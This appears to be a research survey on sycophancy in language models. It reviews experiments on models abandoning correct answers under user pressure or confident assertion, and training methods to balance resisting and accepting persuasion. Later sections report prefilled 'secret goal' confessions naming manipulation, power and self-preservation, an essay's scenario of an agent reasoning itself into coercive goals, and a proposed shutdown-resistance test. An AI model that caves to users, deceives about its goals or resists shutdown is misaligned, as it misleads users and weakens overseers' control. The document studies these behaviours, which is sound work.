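On a trajectory-based account, a model is complying if its conversations converge on agreement with the user, whatever the argument. To test this, an investigator could start the model from different answers, give it users with different opinions, and vary whether they offered good arguments, bad ones or none. If the conversations kept ending in agreement, the model would be showing plasticity. To test persistence, she could ask the model to check its work halfway through, and see whether it returned to its original answer and then drifted back to the user's. A persuaded model's conversations also converge, but on the answer that the better argument supports.

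Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure something close to this convergence. They wrote 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, ranging from sceptical to credulous, and removed any that contained new evidence. They then estimated how far the support a model expresses for a claim moves with the user's attitude. A score of 0 means the support doesn't move, and a score of 20 means it moves about a fifth as far as the user's attitude, in log-odds. This scale can detect a model that becomes vaguer without changing sides. *SPINE* (2026) tracks a similar process over many turns. Its automated judge looks for the point where a model has adopted the user's framing and stopped mentioning the correct fact, even if it hasn't yet asserted the false one.

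On an attributed-desire account, a complying model wants to please the user and believes that agreeing will do so. If it learns that this user enjoys being contradicted, it should start to disagree with her, even when she is right. Convergence on agreement does not predict this change. A model that merely has a habit of agreeing with users should go on agreeing.

A gullible model would also keep agreeing with a user who likes to argue, because her liking for argument has no bearing on whether her claims are true. But it should be just as ready to believe a stranger's claim that the user quotes without taking a side, whereas a model with a habit of agreeing with the user would have no opinion of hers to agree with. An interpretationist could attribute a desire to please or a tendency to overrate what people say, depending on which better predicted the answers in these cases. A representationalist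 would also look for an inner state that represents the user's approval, and check whether altering it changed the answer.

Defenders of the trajectory-based account could say that the target is her approval rather than agreement. But if someone had misinformed the model about what she enjoys, the account would have to mention the model's belief, as it did with the models that Højmark and colleagues misinformed about their grader.

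## What have experiments found about models that change their answers under argument?

If models agree with users because they want approval, they should give way to a user more readily than to anyone else, and more readily when the user will see the answer. In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested both predictions on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test, and kept those that a model answered correctly on its own. They then added a sentence supporting the wrong answer that another model had rated most plausible.

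### Who makes the claim

Different prompts attributed the same wrong answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models changed their answers far more often in response to experts, reference works and tools than in response to users. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, such as 90% of past answers correct rather than 20%. When a user backed one wrong answer and a more credible source backed another, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer.

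Most models changed their answers nearly as much when a user merely said that a lookup tool had given the answer as when the tool itself gave it. So the models were responding mainly to how good the evidence sounded, which a dishonest user can easily exploit.

Hiding the answer from the user changed little. To check that a model understood who would see its answer, the researchers also had it choose between two bets. One earned points only if the user received the reply, and the other earned a fixed amount either way, so the better choice could depend on whether the user would see the reply.

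These results count against the idea that models follow false claims only to win the user's approval. They count less against the idea that training has left models with a habit of agreeing. Only correct answers scored points, with or without an audience, so the experiment shows that users still influence the answers when their approval earns no points. It doesn't show how much more users might influence the answers if their approval did earn points.

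### Resisting users and learning from sources

Shapira and colleagues next asked whether models that resist users are also good at learning from better sources. They added questions that the models had got wrong and had the user or source support the right answer, so that half of the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a reliable source's position 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

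Opus 5 made little distinction between a user's hunch and a reliable source. Its odds of adopting a position were about 1.4 times as high when the position came from the source, whereas Sonnet 5's were about 14 times as high. The figures for users alone don't show this difference, and they make Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5.

The averages don't show which model updated better. If true and false suggestions counted equally, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of users' false suggestions and 96% of the sources' false ones, even if it accepted every true one. Opus 5's 27% would be impressive if the model accepted about half of the sources' true suggestions and none of the false ones, but it would reflect only stubbornness if the model accepted the same share of both.

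Attempts to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect. The researchers instructed models to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer merely because the user objected. The instructions mentioned only users, but the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources. Frontier models with larger reductions in sycophancy also tended to have larger reductions in their willingness to follow reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.87.

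The researchers tested whether the two behaviours share parts of the network by disabling connections in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated how much each connection contributed to sycophantic answers, protected those that mattered most for ordinary tasks, and set 1,000 of the remaining billions to zero. Llama then gave way to users 37.5% of the time on new questions with familiar wording, down from 57.4%. Disabling 1,000 random connections of similar strength made no difference.

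The altered Llama did about as well as before on most tests of reading, knowledge and programming, but it responded less to corrections from reliable sources. When its first answer was wrong and a reliable source gave the right one, it moved towards the right answer by 2.9 in log-odds, compared with 6.1 before. Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, and 30–39% of the connections they found were the same as in the original selection. The overlap was 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, and about 1% when they based the selection on plain factual recall.

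Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is a fault in a generally useful process by which a model revises its answer based on what it reads. The disabled connections are good evidence for that, since they were selected without any examples involving an outside source. But about two-thirds of the connections differed between the two selections, more than sampling alone would explain, so something specific to users may also be involved. Disabling the connections also had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on one-sided agreement in personal advice, so those behaviours may well have a different cause.

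### Signs of a wish to please

One of the study's results fits the approval theory. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when a friend or another person did. But the user's claim may also be better evidence. A user who says "I think the answer is C" has presumably read the question, while "a friend thought it was C" is second-hand, and the user may not believe it.

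Shapira and colleagues separated belief from approval more cleanly by having some users say that they really wanted a certain answer, or would be pleased to hear it. Qwen2.5-7B gave way 74% of the time on these prompts, compared with 51% when users said what they believed. Llama gave way about equally often to both. Wanting an answer to be true is no evidence that it is, so Qwen's result is hard to explain as a response to evidence. It may reflect a wish to please, or the model may have treated "I'd be pleased if you said C" as a request to say C. The researchers ran this test only on the small models.

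Ma and colleagues gave four small models a note containing evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as something the user thought. Every model corrected fewer of its mistakes on average when the note was attributed to the user, which is the opposite of what a simple approval theory predicts. Qwen3-8B corrected 54% with the reference note and 40% with the user's version.

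The most common argument for the approval theory is that training on preferences rewards agreement, because people and the automated systems trained on their judgements tend to prefer replies that agree with the user. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked whether sycophancy appears at that stage. They tested three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each step of training, using three benchmarks.

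After learning from example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before any post-training, SmolLM3 chose the user's side on 71% of opinion questions with two options. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during training that rewarded answers a computer could check.

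The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may learn more from people's preferences. Some replies in the example conversations may also have come from models that had already been through preference training, which would pass on the effects of that training. Knowing when a tendency arose also doesn't show what sustains it now. A model could learn from ordinary text that people in conversations tend to agree, without ever representing anyone's approval.

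### How often models give way

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) gave older models mathematical and medical questions and then objected to their answers. The models changed from wrong to right in 43.52% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%. The researchers called all of these changes (58.19% of cases) sycophantic, though about three-quarters of them were improvements.

*FIGS* (2026) criticises this use of one label for both giving in to pressure and accepting a valid correction. Separating the changes by outcome has the same weakness as Ma and colleagues' answer key. Some of the objections included invented citations, and a model could reach the right answer by relying on an invented citation.

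The wording of an objection can also affect how often models give way, sometimes more than the feature a researcher means to study. Fanous and colleagues reported that models gave way more often when the objection came before their answer than after it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the early objections always named an alternative answer, while the milder late ones didn't. Naming an answer raised agreement with the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both early and late objections named one, models gave way less often to the early ones in three of five comparisons.

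The length of the reply matters too. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), a user told small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and gave no reason. Lee varied how much the model could write before giving its final answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on a general knowledge test:

| Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
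|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With more room, the model often used the objection as a reason to check its work. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, an objection improves accuracy only when its original accuracy is below:

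c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, objections raise accuracy if it starts below 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. Its original accuracy was 66%, so objections helped. A model that was right 90% of the time and changed its answers at the same rates would get worse.

Lee also found that the link between sycophancy and useful updating may depend on replies being short. A probe trained to predict which wrong answers a model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, beyond what could be predicted from the model's confidence, but only when the replies were short. In the main experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the models could reply only with the letter of an option, so some of the link they found may exist because the models had no room to reason. But Lee tested only one objection and no model above 8 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether longer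 replies would weaken the link in Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

Another of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its long replies by conceding to the user, but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. An opening concession is therefore poor evidence that a model has changed its answer, let alone that an argument persuaded it.

Figures from real conversations are lower, but they cover more than changed answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader checked for signs of sycophancy, such as excessive praise or failing to hold a position when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

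Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. At those rates, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy about relationships by only about half a percentage point, so it can't explain most of the gap between relationships and other areas. Anthropic also points out that Claude gets only one side of the story. A model that agrees that a user's partner is to blame may want to please the user, or it may be giving too much weight to the only account it has.

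### Good arguments and confident ones

Kim and Khashabi presented the same disagreement to eight models in several forms. Each model had answered a multiple-choice question, and another model had given a different answer. The first answer was right in about half the cases, and the other model's was right in the rest. The table gives averages for the eight models, all of which are now old.

| How the model met the other answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
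|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own, as a judge | 31% | 56% |
| Full reasoning, in a reply from the user | 45% | 66% |
| Only the answer, in formal wording | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the full argument more often when a user presented it than when they judged it side by side with their own. GPT-4o mini did the reverse. The side-by-side comparison also gave the best balance between corrections and new mistakes. Someone who wants to know whether her objection is sound would probably do better to open a new conversation and ask the model to compare two anonymous answers.

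The last three rows are harder to explain as responses to evidence, because none of them includes a reason for the answer. Models still accepted it 24% of the time overall with the formal wording and 84.5% of the time with the blunt wording. Some of this difference may come from the instructions. The formal wording also included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis, while "The answer should be C" can sound like a correction from someone with an answer key. Even so, a model with good grounds for its own answer shouldn't have dropped it so easily.

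The quality of the reasoning did make some difference. Kim and Khashabi had another model score each argument in 319 pairs out of 25. On average, the user's argument scored 0.89 points higher than the first model's own when that model changed its answer, and 2.58 points lower when it kept its answer. The difference is clear, but it is only about half as large as the typical spread of the scores, so many weaker arguments won. The correlation also doesn't show that better reasoning changed the model's answers, because the better argument was probably right more often, and the model may have recognised the right answer without following the argument for it.

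*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used AI models as judges of legal disputes and tried to separate the substance of an argument from rhetorical skill. The quality of the legal argument had a significant effect in fewer than a third of the set-ups. The study could easily have missed a small effect in the others, so this doesn't show that the substance had no effect there. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model changed its answer because the argument was good.

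### Training models to resist and to accept

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) tests whether models can be trained to resist bad arguments and yield to good ones. The researchers had two models debate trivia questions, generated several possible replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from each one. A reply scored well if it was correct or led to correct answers later. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using examples of justified resistance, justified acceptance, or an equal mixture of both.

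The second column shows how often Llama-3.1-70B adopted false claims from a persistent opponent, and the other columns show its accuracy on trivia before and after a user asked whether it was sure.

| Training | Adopted false claims | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% | 40% |
| Acceptance only | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| Resistance only | 15% | 44% | 43% |
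| Both | 23% | 73% | 73% |

The model trained only to resist persuasion did best against false claims, but it also refused good corrections, and its accuracy varied widely between training runs. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 49% to 64%. It also helped in debates between a strong model and a weak one, where the result otherwise depended heavily on which model spoke first.

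After balanced training, models changed their answers mainly when they already found the alternative more plausible than their own. The other speaker's apparent confidence mattered less. This is better than giving in to a blunt assertion, but a model that relies mostly on its own sense of plausibility may be slow to learn something surprising from a reliable source. The trivia debates also gave models little practice at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

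Ma and colleagues had less success in 2026. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to withstand pressure on a fact-checking task cut its unjustified changes of answer by 33 percentage points, but also cut its justified corrections by about 50. Training models both to withstand pressure and to accept justified corrections helped more, but the trade-off remained in seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The two results don't contradict, because Ma and colleagues tested whether models learn from written evidence, whereas Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained and tested mostly on conversations between models.

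Another approach doesn't change the model's training. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent records its claims, its confidence in each and the checks behind them before it reads the user's reply. For example, a coding agent might write "80% sure the fault is in the date file, because this test fails." It could then compare the user's objection with that record, and an observer could see whether the objection addressed the failing test.

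### Asking a model about its own goals

Users also argue with models about what the models themselves want. A user might tell an assistant that anything able to plan must have goals, or that a program that predicts text can't have any, and the assistant may agree with either claim. There is no answer key for these claims, and people disagree about what would make them true.

Some testimony of this kind comes from prefilling, in which a researcher writes the beginning of a model's reply and the model continues it as its own. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and prefilled its private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. Claude continued with a plan to make paperclips, a goal familiar from stories about dangerous AI. The researchers thought it very unlikely that training had given Claude this goal.

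A follow-up post, *What secret goals does Claude think it has?*, repeats the experiment with 100 completions from each of two versions of Claude.

| Kind of goal | Opus 4.0 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Silly, such as turning things into cheese | 26% | 3% |
| Paperclips | 13% | 18% |
| Manipulation or power | 8% | 38% |
| World domination or harm | 10% | 10% |
| Helpful or kind | 15% | 5% |
| Flattery, trust or self-preservation | 9% | 8% |
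| Other | 19% | 18% |

If a model had one secret goal and could report it, repeated attempts should mostly name the same one. These completions name different goals, so the model is more likely inventing them than reporting a real one. The prefilled words also presuppose a secret goal, so even a model without one has to name something to finish the sentence, and the resulting confession is not evidence that the model has a secret goal.

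The larger share of answers about manipulation and power in Opus 4.5 could reflect a change in what the model wants or, equally, in what it expects a misaligned AI to say. Commenters on the post suggested that Claude was playing a role, joking, or reacting to what was obviously a test. One of them tried the older Opus 3, and in 40% of its replies it said it was joking.

Opus 4.5 also took back what it had written in 58% of completions, compared with 4% for Opus 4.0. In some of these, it said that someone had inserted the reasoning and that it had no hidden goals. This was partly right, since a person had written the opening words, but the model had written the goal that followed. The model may have had some access to how it had produced the text, or it may just have noticed that the text was unlike Claude. A researcher could test this by inserting words that sound exactly like Claude and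 checking whether the model still recognises them as someone else's.

A model's denial that it has hidden goals isn't much better evidence than a confession. Developers train models in how to describe themselves, so a model could learn to deny having hidden goals without examining anything. A confident claim about a model's nature can presumably also change what the model says about itself, since in the experiments with outside sources, a textbook's supposed endorsement of a wrong answer could make a model give up a correct answer to an exam question.

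Long conversations have sometimes changed models' answers. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, a 2025 essay, mentions that GPT-4o fairly often claimed to be conscious and to have the goal of surviving. The essay reports finding no experiments that directly tested what happens when a model reasons at length about its goals.

The main concern in the essay is that a model might argue itself into a new view of its goals without a user's help. A future agent gathering product reviews might ask why it is doing so, trace the task back to the user's request, and then ask why it follows users' requests at all. It could conclude that following instructions is simply its goal, or that preventing harm matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. If the agent kept either conclusion in its memory and acted on it in later tasks, describing its goals that way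 would have made the description more accurate.

An investigator could test whether argument changes a coding agent's goals or only what it says. She might persuade one copy of the agent that it wants to keep running and another that it has no goals. With each argument still in the conversation, she would give both copies a task that ended with shutting themselves down. If both shut down equally readily, the arguments had probably changed only what the agents said. If the first copy stalled, she would still need to compare it with a copy that nobody had argued with, because the argument might have given it a goal that it didn't have before.
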